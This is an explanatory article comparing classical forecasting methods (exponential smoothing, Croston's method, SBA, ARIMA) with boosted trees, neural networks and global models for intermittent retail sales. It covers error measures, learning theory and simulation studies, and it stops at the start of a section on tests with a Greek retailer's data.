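# When machine learning beats classical methods at forecasting product-level sales

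## What is compared: sales series, forecasting methods and error measures

Retail demand forecasting means estimating how many units of each product customers will buy in a coming period. Retailers need these estimates in fine detail to decide how much to order, how much stock to hold in each store and when to send the next delivery. A chain keeps a sales record for each stock-keeping unit (SKU), which is one distinct product down to its size and flavour, and usually a separate record for every store that sells it. The US retailer Walmart released a sample of such records for the M5 competition, a public forecasting contest in 2020. Even this sample, which covers 3,049 products in ten stores, contains 30,490 daily series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*).

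The chain has too many series to study one by one, so it has to choose a procedure that forecasts them automatically. For decades the usual choice was a short formula, fitted separately to each product's past sales. The newer option is a single flexible model that learns from all the products at once and can also use prices, holidays and promotions. Which of the two forecasts better depends a good deal on the characteristics of the sales records and on how errors are measured.

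### The sales record of one product in one store

The daily sales of one product in one store (an SKU-store series) are small whole numbers, and very often zero. A slow seller's sales over ten days might be 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023) reports that about 60.1% of the daily figures in the Walmart data are zeros, counting from each product's first sale, which leaves out the days before the product was stocked.

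Daily product sales have regular patterns, but the many zeros make them faint. Shoppers favour some days of the week, which is plain in a store's total sales, but a product that sells five units in ten days has too few sales to show a weekly pattern. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, computed 836 statistics for each series from its daily sales, and again from weekly and monthly totals. After screening the statistics for usefulness and overlap, they kept 42. Only ten of those came from the daily figures, against 22 from the weekly totals.

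Prices and promotions also affect sales, to different degrees at different chains. Walmart keeps its prices consistently low, whereas Corporación Favorita, a grocery chain with published data on stores in Ecuador, and a large Greek supermarket chain use discounts to drive sales. The Greek stores also close on most Sundays, so their records contain zeros that do not reflect demand. Forecasters call any input other than past sales an explanatory variable. Those in the Walmart files include the average price for each week, a list of holidays and sporting events, and a marker for the days when a state's stores accept purchases under SNAP, the federal food-aid programme.

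Many series are short. The Walmart data span more than five years, but many products went on sale partway through, and Theodorou and colleagues count an average of 1,507 days per series. *Comparison of statistical and machine learning methods for daily SKU demand forecasting* (Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues, 2020) uses 3,300 products from a Greek retailer, each with between 175 and 311 days of sales, which is less than the full year any method needs to learn a yearly season.

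The record also shows sales rather than demand, and no forecasting method corrects for this by itself. A zero can mean that nobody wanted the product. It can also mean that customers wanted it but the shelf was empty (a stockout) or the goods were in the wrong place, as *M5 Competition Uncertainty* (2021) points out for the Walmart data. If four customers would have bought a product that was out of stock, the record still has a zero, and any method fitted to it will forecast too low. The test also scores forecasts against later sales rather than later demand, so a forecast of four for a day with an empty shelf counts as an error of four. The explanatory variables in the Walmart files don't include stock levels, so contestants could not separate the two kinds of zero with any certainty. The price column helps a little, because a missing price means that the store did not sell the product that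 week.

### Smooth, erratic, intermittent and lumpy series

Two numbers determine the class of each series. The average inter-demand interval is the mean number of days from one sale to the next, so sales on consecutive days are one day apart. The squared coefficient of variation measures how much the size of a sale varies. It is the variance of the sizes divided by the square of their mean, calculated only over days with a sale. In the ten-day record above, the two sales are five days apart. Their sizes, 3 and 2, have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the squared coefficient of variation is 0.25/6.25, or 0.04.

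The usual cut-offs are 4/3 for the gap, or a sale on three days out of four, and 0.5 for the squared variation. By these cut-offs the ten-day record is "intermittent", meaning that sales are rare but similar in size. (Forecasters also use "intermittent demand" loosely for any series with many zeros, including lumpy ones.) The table defines the classes and gives the share of series in each, for three chains (from Theodorou and colleagues) and for the 3,300 Greek products of Spiliotis and colleagues.

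| Class | Average gap | Squared variation of sale sizes | Walmart (M5), by store | Favorita, by store | Greek chain, by warehouse | Greek retailer, region of Attica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | below 4/3 | below 0.5 | 6.8% | 23.1% | 10.6% | 38.3% |
| Erratic | below 4/3 | above 0.5 | 2.9% | 20.7% | 18.1% | 40.2% |
| Intermittent | above 4/3 | below 0.5 | 73.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 7.3% |
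| Lumpy | above 4/3 | above 0.5 | 17.0% | 30.9% | 41.8% | 14.2% |

Nine in ten of the Walmart series have long gaps between sales, compared with about one in five of the Attica products. Much of the difference arises because the Attica figures are totals for a whole region, and a product that sells on two days a week in one shop sells somewhere in the region almost every day. Results from the Attica data therefore apply mostly to products that sell steadily. Online sales can be even sparser than Walmart's. The e-commerce company in *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) had a higher share of zeros in its sales data than either Walmart or Favorita.

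The classes were designed to choose between classical methods. In *On the categorization of demand patterns*, Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005) objected to software that sorted products by arbitrary limits and only then looked for a method to suit each group. They instead derived the expected squared error of three classical methods and set the class borders where the method with the lowest error changes. Their original cut-offs were 1.32 and 0.49; 4/3 and 0.5 are the rounded form. When they checked the rule on 3,000 monthly series from the car industry, the methods mostly ranked as the theory predicted. The derivation doesn't cover machine learning, so there is no theoretical reason for a learned model to start or stop beating classical methods at a gap of 4/3 days. Later studies use the classes as convenient labels for how sparse and how uneven a series is.

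### Exponential smoothing, Croston's method and SBA

A classical method is a forecaster whose form someone has fixed in advance, leaving only a few numbers to fit to past sales. Simple exponential smoothing is the plainest one in wide use. After each day it moves the forecast part of the way towards what the store just sold:

$$\hat y_{t+1} = \alpha\, y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat y_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the sales of day $t$, $\hat y_t$ is the forecast for that day, and $\alpha$ is the smoothing constant, between 0 and 1. The forecast is a weighted average of all past sales, with smaller weights on older sales. Spiliotis and colleagues picked $\alpha$ for each product between 0.1 and 0.3, and the method needs no other fitting. More complex exponential smoothing models add terms for trend and season. ARIMA, the other standard classical family, predicts a series from its own recent values and recent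 errors.

The formula works poorly when sales are sparse. Suppose the forecast is 0.75 a day and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A day without sales lowers it to 0.675, a sale of 5 the next day raises it to 1.11, and ten more days without sales lower it to 0.39. Averaged over all days, the forecasts are about right, but they are highest just after a sale. A shop that reorders after every sale would therefore base its orders on forecasts that tend to be too high.

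J. D. Croston proposed a remedy in 1972. His method keeps two running estimates, one of the size of a sale, $\hat z$, and one of the gap between sales, $\hat p$. It smooths each of them separately and updates them only on days with a sale. The forecast per day is the size divided by the gap:

$$\hat y = \frac{\hat z}{\hat p}$$

A size estimate of 3 units and a gap estimate of 4 days give a forecast of 0.75 units a day. Suppose the store next sells 5 units, two days after its previous sale. With a smoothing constant of 0.1, the new size estimate is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2, and the new gap estimate is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8. The forecast rises to 3.2/3.8, or 0.84 units a day, and stays there until the next sale.

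Croston believed that his forecasts were right on average. They run slightly high, because the gap estimate sits in the denominator. If it is 3 half of the time and 5 the other half, it averages 4, but the average of 1/3 and 1/5 is 0.267 and not 0.25. Aris Syntetos and John Boylan showed this and proposed multiplying the forecast by a correction factor, giving what the literature calls the Syntetos–Boylan approximation, or SBA:

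$$\hat y = \left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)\frac{\hat z}{\hat p}$$

Syntetos and Boylan (2006) specify in *Comments on the attribution of an intermittent demand estimator* that the $\alpha$ in the factor is the smoothing constant for the gaps. In the worked example, the factor of 0.95 lowers the forecast from 0.84 to 0.80.

Teunter and Sani (2009), in *On the bias of Croston's forecasting method*, found that the SBA correction can leave a downward bias larger than the upward one it removes. For a product that sells every day, the gap estimate is always exactly 1, so Croston's method reduces to ordinary smoothing and has no bias, but SBA still lowers the forecast by 5%. With an average gap of four days, the standard approximations put Croston's forecast about 4% too high and SBA's about 1% too low, so the correction reduces the bias.

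Another weakness of both methods is that they update their estimates only when a sale occurs, so a discontinued product keeps its last forecast indefinitely. The Teunter–Syntetos–Babai method (TSB), from 2011, replaces the gap between sales with the probability of a sale on any given day and updates that probability daily, so the forecast falls towards zero once sales stop. Another approach, ADIDA, adds sales up over blocks of days, which removes most of the zeros, then smooths the block totals and spreads the result back over the days. A study of slow sellers that leaves out these methods and compares its machine-learning model only with ordinary smoothing uses a weak benchmark.

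### How boosted trees and neural networks forecast

A machine-learning method starts with a flexible form and learns the relation between inputs and sales from the data. Most of the successful ones in retail use gradient-boosted trees, which have no built-in notion of time, so the forecaster must first rewrite the sales history as a table. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (Nasios and Vogklis, 2023), which describes an entry in the M5 competition, lists turning the task into a regression on a single day's sales among the key points of its approach. Each row of the table stands for one product in one store on one day. One column contains that day's sales, which the model must predict, and the others contain possible predictors. *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* (2026) uses a typical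 set of predictors on the Walmart data: sales some days earlier ("lags"), rolling averages of earlier sales, calendar columns, the price, and codes for the product and the store.

A decision tree splits the rows by a series of yes-or-no questions (is it Saturday? is the price below two dollars?) and predicts one value for each final group. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors that remain. Suppose a product sells 0.5 a day on average, 1.1 on Saturdays and 0.4 on other days. Boosting starts by predicting 0.5 everywhere, which leaves average errors of +0.6 on Saturdays and −0.1 otherwise. The first tree splits on Saturday and predicts those two errors. Only a fraction of each is added, say a tenth, so the predictions become 0.56 and 0.49. The second tree is fitted to the remaining +0.54 and −0.09, and a few hundred more follow, some splitting on price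 or last week's sales. Small steps make the trees less likely to fit random variation in the data, but the risk remains when sales are noisy, so forecasters test the number of trees, their depth and the step size on a held-back period of sales.

The chain needs forecasts for several weeks at once, so the forecaster must also choose how to handle recent sales that are not yet known. If one column contains yesterday's sales, the forecaster can fill it in for tomorrow but not for the day after. The recursive method forecasts tomorrow, enters that forecast in the table as if it were a sale, and moves on a day. Errors then feed into later forecasts. On slow sellers, the inputs also stop matching the training data, because the trees were trained on lags that were whole numbers, mostly zero, and now get fractions such as 0.5. The direct method either uses only columns that the chain can fill on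 the day it makes the forecast, such as sales at least 28 days before the target day, or fits a separate model for each day or week ahead. This avoids the feedback but requires older information or more models. With either method, explanatory variables help only if their future values are known. A chain knows next month's holidays and sets its own prices, but next month's weather is itself a forecast.

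Spiliotis and colleagues instead had every machine-learning method forecast one day ahead and used that single value for all 24 days of the test, so that the forecasts would be as flat as those of simple smoothing. This makes the comparison between formulas fair, but it also means that none of their machine-learning methods could forecast higher sales on Saturdays than on other days.

Neural networks can use the same table. A network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function after each, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. The small networks of Spiliotis and colleagues took the last one to four weeks of a product's sales, rescaled between 0 and 1, and forecast the next day's sales. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM read a series in order and carry internal values forward from day to day, so the forecaster has less work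 to do in choosing lags. The LSTM and the boosted trees in *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* used the same past sales and explanatory variables. When a study gives its models the same inputs, differences in accuracy come from the models themselves.

### One model for each series, or one for all

A local model is fitted to one series, while a global model is a single model fitted to many series together, an approach many papers call cross-learning. Exponential smoothing, Croston's method and ARIMA are nearly always used as local models, so each product has its own estimates and nothing that happens to one product affects the forecast for another. Boosted trees can be either local or global. Trees fitted to a single Walmart series have on average 1,507 rows to learn from, well over half of which record no sale, while trees fitted to all 30,490 series at once have about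 46 million rows.

The larger table helps most with effects that are rare in any one series. Two years of a product's sales include only two Easters, so a model fitted to that product alone can hardly separate the effect of Easter from chance. A global model can use the sales of thousands of products over the same two Easters. If those sales respond alike, it can estimate the effect and apply it even to a product introduced last month. If they respond differently, the model needs columns that distinguish the products. In theory, one model for all products can match a separate model for each, but how much it gains in practice has to be tested.

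Spiliotis and colleagues ran such a test by training the same seven machine-learning methods both ways. For the global versions, they rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1, drew three windows of past sales at random from each of the 3,300 products, and fitted one model to all the windows. They also tried adding two columns, the average gap between a product's sales and the squared variation of those sales, so that the model could treat sparse and steady sellers differently. They used only three windows per product to save computing time, which probably makes the global versions look weaker than they could be.

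Most comparisons change several things at once. For example, a single boosted-tree model trained on many products, with prices and holidays as inputs, may be compared with exponential smoothing fitted to each product separately. The two methods differ in the form of the model, the number of series behind each forecast and the information available. If the trees forecast more accurately, any of these three differences may be the cause.

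Researchers disagree about whether the first of these differences is real. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022), in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, argue that the division into "statistical" and "machine learning" methods does not reflect fundamental differences and is "probably of a tribal nature". Some methods are hard to classify. A linear regression on lagged sales and prices belongs to both traditions, and exponential smoothing also learns from data, if only one number. Li, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*, combine the two kinds of method by using boosted trees to set the weights for averaging a pool of forecasts, including traditional ones. Spiliotis and colleagues concede that the classification is not trivial and adopt a working rule that a method is statistical if it prescribes how the data arise, and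 machine learning if it allows the relations to be learned. Under this rule, smoothing, moving averages and Croston's method are statistical, while trees and neural networks are machine learning. The M4 competition of 2018, the predecessor of M5, used the same criterion, and the names "classical" and "machine learning" match it well enough for the methods that retailers choose between.

### Measuring the error

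Forecast error is commonly stated as a percentage of actual sales. This fails for products that sell nothing on most days, because it means dividing by zero. The natural replacement is the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and sales in units, but it also fails for these products, in a less obvious way.

In the earlier example of ten days with sales of 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, the store sold five units, or 0.5 a day. One forecaster predicts 0.5 for every day and another predicts zero.

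| Forecast for every day | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.05 |

The forecast of zero has a much lower absolute error, but a store that followed it would never reorder. The constant forecast that minimises absolute error is the median, the middle value when the days are sorted by sales, and the median is zero in any series with more than half zeros. Squared error is smallest at the mean, which is the figure a store needs to replace what it sells. Li and colleagues note that a flat forecast of zero is frequently "best" on absolute error when demand is highly intermittent, and both Spiliotis and colleagues and the M5 organisers chose squared errors for this reason.

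Some studies report the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of sales, which is defined as long as the product sold something. *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* uses it in place of the ordinary percentage error for this reason. But WAPE still favors the forecast of zero, which scores 100% on the ten days, while the forecast of 0.5 scores 160%. A study that reports only absolute errors on slow sellers may therefore favor the method that forecasts lowest.

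Squared errors in units have their own drawback, which is that a product selling hundreds a day would swamp everything else in an average over products. The root mean squared scaled error, or RMSSE, deals with this by dividing by a measure of how much the same series jumped about in the past:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}$$

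The forecaster has $n$ days of history and predicts the next $h$. The numerator is the mean squared error of those predictions. The denominator is the mean squared error, over the history, of a forecaster who simply repeats the previous day's sales. Lower is better. Makridakis and colleagues start the denominator at a product's first sale, because the empty days before its launch would otherwise make the past look calmer than it was and inflate the score. (M5 then combined the scores of all its series into one figure, the WRMSSE, with weights that follow the value of sales.)

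Suppose the product's past sales looked just like these ten days. The nine squared day-to-day changes add up to 26, an average of 2.89. The forecast of zero has an RMSSE of 0.67 and the forecast of 0.5 has 0.60. Both are well below 1, even though the forecast of zero is useless. Repeating yesterday's sales is a very poor forecast for a product that sells in bursts, so a score under 1 is not evidence of skill. The scores are meaningful only when compared with those of other methods on the same series.

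A method can have a low squared error and still forecast too high or too low on average, so Spiliotis and colleagues also report this tendency, called bias. They measure it as the absolute value of the average error over the test period, divided by the average size of past daily changes. Over the ten days, the forecast of zero is 0.5 a day too low on average, and the forecast of 0.5 has no bias.

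The same ten days show why good methods differ little in RMSSE for single products in single stores. A forecast of exactly the right average, 0.5 units a day, still has a mean squared error of 1.05, all of it from random variation in daily sales. A worse method that forecasts 0.4 is 20% too low, which a buyer who orders by it will notice, but its mean squared error is only 1.06. Its RMSSE is 0.606 instead of 0.603, about 0.5% higher.

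## Theory and simulation: series length and learning across series

The ten-day record in the previous section averages 0.5 units a day, but ten days are too few to estimate the true average reliably. Daily sales have a standard deviation of about one unit, and the typical error of an estimated average shrinks only with the square root of the number of days, to about 0.3 after ten days, 0.1 after 100 and 0.05 after 400. A forecaster therefore needs more than a year of sales to tell an average of 0.4 from one of 0.5 with any confidence.

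Estimating a weekly pattern requires seven averages instead of one. The shortest of the Greek retailer's series has 175 days, or 25 of each weekday. For a product as variable as the one above, each weekday average would typically be off by 0.2 units, which is 40% of its mean sales. A model flexible enough to give every weekday its own level will treat chance differences between weekdays as real and repeat them, which makes its forecasts worse. This is called overfitting. Simple exponential smoothing fits only one number, so it overfits very little, but it can't represent a real weekly pattern.

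Pooling bases each estimate on more observations. If 100 such products share a weekly pattern, a model trained on all of them has 2,500 observations of each weekday, and the typical error falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The M5 training files contain at most 1,913 days for any one series, but about 58 million rows across all 30,490 series (46 million if each series starts at its first sale). However, a pooled model may impose the common pattern on products that don't follow it.

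### What a single model can reproduce

Series do not have to be similar for pooling to work. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) proved in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that, for any set of series and any local method, some single global model gives exactly the same forecasts. Forecasters usually attribute the success of pooling to similarity, which would imply that pooling dissimilar products is a mistake. *ModelRadar* (2025), for example, explains that the series in a database are often related, as the sales of similar retail products are, so a model can learn patterns from some series that are hard to detect in others.

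The theorem holds because a local method is a fixed procedure that turns a sales history into a forecast. Products with identical histories must get identical forecasts, since the history is the method's only input. When histories differ, a single function can assign a different forecast to each. One function can therefore reproduce the local method's forecasts for every product in the set. The theorem guarantees only that such a function exists, and training may fail to find it.

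The theorem also assumes that the global model uses each product's whole history. In practice the model takes a fixed number of past values as inputs, which Montero-Manso and Hyndman call its memory. Suppose the memory is 28 days and two products have sold nothing for a month. One sells well every summer, and the other has almost stopped selling. Separate models fitted to their full histories could tell them apart, but a global model with only those 28 values must give both the same forecast. A global model needs a longer memory than the local models it replaces.

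A small example shows what the extra memory does. One series shrinks by a factor of 0.5 each period and another by a factor of 0.9. A local model needs one past value for each: next = 0.5 × last for the first series, next = 0.9 × last for the second. No single rule with one past value fits both, but a rule with two does:

$$\text{next} = 1.4 \times \text{last} - 0.45 \times \text{the one before}$$

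For the first series, 100 and 50 give 70 − 45 = 25, which is half of 50. For the second, 100 and 90 give 126 − 45 = 81, which is nine-tenths of 90. The rule works because the last two values show how fast the series is shrinking.

Noise makes the shared rule less accurate. Suppose that chance raises the 50 to 55, while the underlying decline continues and the next value should still be 25. The series' own rule forecasts 27.5, an error of 2.5. The shared rule forecasts 77 − 45 = 32, an error of 7, because a chance increase affects its forecast in the same way as a slower decline. A model trained on noisy series will therefore learn different weights and need more past values to average out the noise. It can also use columns that describe each product directly. But if a linear model gets a separate set of weights for every product code, it is equivalent to a collection of local models and loses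 the benefit of pooling.

### The generalisation bound

The theorem shows that a global model can match local ones, but gives no reason to expect it to do better. For that, Montero-Manso and Hyndman used a standard result from learning theory that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data used to fit it. For $K$ series, the limit has the same form for local and global methods:

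$$\text{new error} < \text{past error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

- The past error is the average error on the sales used for fitting, and the new error is the expected error on new sales. Both run on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $N$ is the effective number of observations in each series. It is smaller than the number of days, because neighbouring days resemble each other.
- $C$ is the number of candidates from which the method chooses. For a global method, it is the number of forecasting rules considered for the whole set. For a local method, it is the product $C_1 C_2 \cdots C_K$ of the numbers considered for each series.
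- $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the limit fails, for example 5%.

The square-root term is a penalty that grows with the number of rules a method can choose from, because with more rules, one is more likely to fit the past by luck. A local method chooses a rule separately for each series, so with three rules and $K$ series it has $3^K$ possible combinations. A global method chooses one rule for all the series, so its number of candidates stays the same however many series the chain adds.

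Suppose there are 1,000 series with 100 effective observations each, and $\delta$ is 5%. If the local method has 1,000 candidate rules per series, its penalty is 0.19. A global method with a million candidates has a penalty of 0.009. The global model can therefore be far more complex than any one local model, fit past sales somewhat worse, and still have the better guarantee. Exponential smoothing fitted to thousands of products has thousands of separately chosen constants, so it isn't necessarily simpler than a neural network, despite the common intuition that it is.

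The bound has weak points for retail. It limits only the worst-case error, so a method with a smaller bound can still have a larger error. It applies to the average over the set, so an individual product may still do better with its own model. It covers new sales of the same products but not products left out of training. The most serious problem is that the derivation assumes independent series. The products in one store share the same weather, holidays and customers, so 1,000 products contain less information than 1,000 independent series would. Montero-Manso and Hyndman acknowledge that heavy dependence removes the guarantee.

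The paper's tests on real data mostly agree with the theory. On 617 monthly series from the first M competition, a single linear rule using 25 past values forecast more accurately than ARIMA models fitted separately to each series, which needed about 1,600 parameters in all. Across four collections of mostly business and economic series, the local methods fitted the past better than the global ones, but their errors rose more on new data, which is a sign of overfitting.

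Pooling very different series did reduce accuracy. Montero-Manso and Hyndman pooled all 100,000 series of the M4 competition, from hourly to yearly, and measured the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), the counterpart of RMSSE for absolute errors. ARIMA scored 0.762, a pooled linear rule 0.928 and a pooled neural network 0.815. Adding inputs that describe each series, such as its frequency, improved the network's score to 0.760. They also split the monthly M4 series at random into ten groups and fitted a linear rule to each, which beat one rule for the whole set. Series in a random group are no more alike than those in the whole set, so the gain came from the flexibility of fitting several rules. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) extends this idea by choosing the groups from the data, with a penalty for each additional model and single-series models as a fallback.

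### Simulated series with known rules

Real data cannot show how much similarity between series matters, because nobody knows the process that generated the data. *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara, 2020) therefore uses series simulated from five known processes. Two are linear. In one, the next value is a weighted sum of the last three values plus noise, and in the other it is a multiple of the value one season earlier plus noise. The other three are nonlinear. The threshold process switches between linear rules when the series crosses a set level, the logistic map is a chaotic model of population growth, and the Mackey–Glass equation models fluctuations in white blood cell counts.

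For each process they varied the length of the series (from 18 to 180 values for the simplest process, and up to 600 for the logistic map) and the number of series, from one to 100. They also varied how much the series differed. In "alike" sets, all the series follow the same rule with the same weights, while in "different" sets each of the 100 series has its own weights. They repeated most scenarios on 1,000 simulated data sets, and those that needed the most computation on 100.

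The global methods were LightGBM (boosted trees), two kinds of neural network and a pooled linear regression. The local methods were linear models fitted to each series and, for the threshold process, a local version of the true model. The table gives the symmetric percentage error, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and actual values. These errors are comparable only within a row.

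| Process | 100 series | Length | Best local model | Pooled linear regression | Pooled LightGBM | Pooled recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, three past values | alike | 18 | 18.8 | 17.7 | 19.3 | 18.1 |
| Linear, three past values | different | 180 | 19.9 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 20.9 |
| Linear, seasonal | alike | 24 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Linear, seasonal | different | 240 | 21.2 | 22.0 | 22.8 | 22.2 |
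| Threshold | alike | 60 | 22.3 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| Threshold | different | 240 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.8 | 25.9 |
| Logistic map | alike | 60 | 57.7 | 53.4 | 50.4 | 49.2 |
| Logistic map | different | 600 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Mackey–Glass | alike | 60 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Mackey–Glass | different | 240 | 10.9 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 6.8 |

Local models forecast better than global models when the process generating the data is linear, the series differ from one another, and each series is long enough to fit. Under these conditions, the global models were 5% to 10% worse on the simplest process. When the series are short, global models do better even if the series differ, at least compared with local models that have many weights. A local linear model with ten past values as inputs was the worst method at the shortest lengths but beat every global model when each series had 180 values.

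Fitting short series separately increases error, most clearly in the simplest process. Hewamalage and colleagues supplied the same 1,800 values either as one long series or as 100 series of 18. Splitting the data raised the error of the ten-input local model from 17.6 to 32.9, while the error of LightGBM, a global model fitted to all the series together, stayed at 19.3.

LightGBM was still less accurate than the pooled linear regression on that process, because trees approximate a straight line by a series of steps and need a lot of data to do it well. Pooling and flexibility are separate advantages, and a pooled linear model is the benchmark that separates their effects. Flexibility clearly improves accuracy on the nonlinear processes. LightGBM was also fast, taking ten seconds on one set of 100 threshold series, compared with 111 seconds for the local linear models and three hours for the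 recurrent network.

In a further experiment on the logistic map, Hewamalage and colleagues mixed series from four versions of the process and added a column identifying each series's version. The recurrent network's error fell from 38.3 to 36.7 and LightGBM's from 37.4 to 37.1. Retailers have similar labels in their product categories and store codes.

### The dispute over series length

Two years before these simulations, the evidence seemed to favour classical methods. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) fitted eight classical and ten machine-learning methods separately to 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition, then forecast the last 18 months of each. The series were mostly business and economic data, each 81 to 126 months long. For most of the machine-learning methods, they selected between one and five past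 months as inputs, after removing seasonality and trend.

One month ahead, the symmetric percentage error was 7.1% for automatic exponential smoothing, 7.2% for ARIMA, 8.2% for a Bayesian neural network (the best machine-learning method) and 11.7% for the LSTM. Repeating the last value with a seasonal adjustment gave an error of 8.6%, which was lower than that of half the machine-learning methods. Over all 18 months, the error was 10.9% for the best classical method and 12.1% for the Bayesian network. The gap was narrower in MASE, at 0.89 for ARIMA and 0.93 for the network, which beat simple exponential smoothing (0.97) on this measure.

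Makridakis and colleagues also found overfitting. A standard neural network fitted past data more closely than ARIMA (2.1% error against 2.6%) but forecast less accurately (8.4% error against 7.2%). They cautioned that much longer series might change the result.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, tested how series length affects the comparison between classical and machine-learning methods. They collected 90 series of at least 1,000 observations from fields such as healthcare, physics and economics, and cut each to 1,000. They fitted five classical and five machine-learning methods to the first 18 observations, forecast the next value, added the true value to the data, and repeated this to the end of the series. At each step they ranked the ten methods by error on each series and averaged the ranks over the 90 series.

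With up to 144 observations, classical methods ranked better than machine learning, as in the 2018 study. Machine learning overtook them as the series grew longer, but only for forecasts one step ahead. For these one-step forecasts, a rule-based model had the best average rank across all lengths, 5.11, followed by ARIMA with 5.26. For forecasts of the next 18 values, the two groups ranked about equally as the series grew, and machine learning never gained a clear lead. ARIMA had the best average rank, 4.77, followed by the rule-based model with 4.95.

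This supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, "Size Matters", suggests. Series length changes how the methods rank, but even with 1,000 observations machine learning had no advantage in forecasting several steps ahead, which matters most to retailers because they order stock days or weeks in advance. Cerqueira and colleagues used the recursive method for these forecasts, and suggest that longer series or a different multi-step method might help. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. Most importantly for retail, both studies fitted every model to one series at a time, so neither tests a global model that learns from thousands of short series.

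More recent work weakens the 2018 result in several ways. In *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (2026), a random forest (an average of 500 decision trees) was more accurate than automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA even without pooling. Accuracy evidently depends on the choice of machine-learning method and the preparation of its inputs as well as on series length.

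*The Simulacrum* (2026) isolates the effect of length more cleanly. Its series come from exponential-smoothing processes, so the classical method has exactly the right form and only has to estimate its constants. The paper compares maximum likelihood, the standard way to estimate them from a single series, with a neural network trained on many simulated series of the same kind. With enough training, the network beat maximum likelihood on series of 16, 32 and 64 values. It needed less training for shorter series, and on long series both methods reached the same error. Short histories therefore hurt even a correctly chosen classical formula, because a few dozen values are too few to estimate its constants precisely.

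Pretrained forecasting models extend the same idea to series of every kind. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared Google's TimesFM-3 with classical models on series simulated from nine processes at four lengths, and TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 22 of the 36 combinations. One difficulty for the classical models was recognising seasons. Given 24 months of a process with a yearly season, automatic exponential smoothing chose a seasonal form for 8.5% of the series and automatic ARIMA for none.

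For sparse product sales, Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, measured how the value of pooling falls as a product's own history grows. Their method estimates the probability of a sale as a weighted average of the product's own record and that of its group. The weight on the product's own record is

$$\lambda = \frac{n}{n+\phi}$$

where $n$ is the number of periods observed and $\phi$ is larger when the products in the group resemble each other more. Suppose $\phi$ is 12, and a product sold in three of its first six months while its group sells in 20% of months. Then $\lambda$ is 1/3, and the estimate is 30%, well below the product's own 50%. After 60 months, $\lambda$ is 0.83 and the group hardly counts.

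Bai and Chu tested this on five public datasets with over 19,000 series. On the two where pooling helped most, both monthly, switching it off raised the error by 5% and 12% when each product had six months of history, but by only about 1% at full length. Pooling can still be necessary when histories are long. If the forecaster discounts old sales because demand drifts, the effective history stops growing. A discount of 5% per period caps $n$ at 20, so $\lambda$ in the example cannot exceed 0.63.

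### What simulated series leave out

The processes that Hewamalage and colleagues simulated have no prices, promotions or stockouts, and none generates small whole numbers with long runs of zeros. Each series follows one rule throughout, whereas a real product can lose shelf space or face a new competitor. The researchers also chose the amount of noise, so the size of the gaps in the table doesn't apply to single products in single stores, where random variation accounts for most of the error.

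Another difference is that simulated series have independent random shocks, while the 58 million Walmart rows all come from the same 1,913 days. Data on thousands of products can show precisely how one heatwave affected sales, but not how much the next heatwave's effect will differ.

Results on real product data also depart from the theory on the effect of memory length. Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that a longer memory improved global models on most of their data sets, but not on two with intermittent series: weekly profits of single products at Dominick's, a US grocery chain, and monthly sales of car parts. On these two, global models with a very short memory beat the local methods by a wide margin but got worse as the memory grew. Montero-Manso and Hyndman had no good explanation for this.

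*Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026) similarly reports that global models generally beat local ones on sparse series, provided the global models are simple. Complex networks also did well on the M5 data, because those data include many long and fairly steady series. A retailer with fewer products or shorter records than Walmart can't count on a large network doing as well.

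## Tests on the sales records of single retailers

A retailer's own records can include the prices, promotions and long runs of zero sales that simulated series lack. Researchers hold back the last weeks or months of sales, forecast them from the earlier data and compare the errors. The results vary widely. Boosted trees beat the best classical method by 4% at a Greek chain and by 60% at a chain in Southeast Europe. Differences in test setup probably explain much of the gap.

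### Eighteen methods on a year of Greek sales

Spiliotis and colleagues used the 2017 sales of 3,300 products in Attica, from fruit and frozen food to wine and cleaning equipment. They first forecast sales for 24 trading days from mid-September, a period based on the company's lead time (the wait between an order and its delivery). They then added the actual sales for those days to the history, forecast the next 24, and so on to the end of the year. Each method made four rounds of forecasts, or 316,800 daily figures in all.

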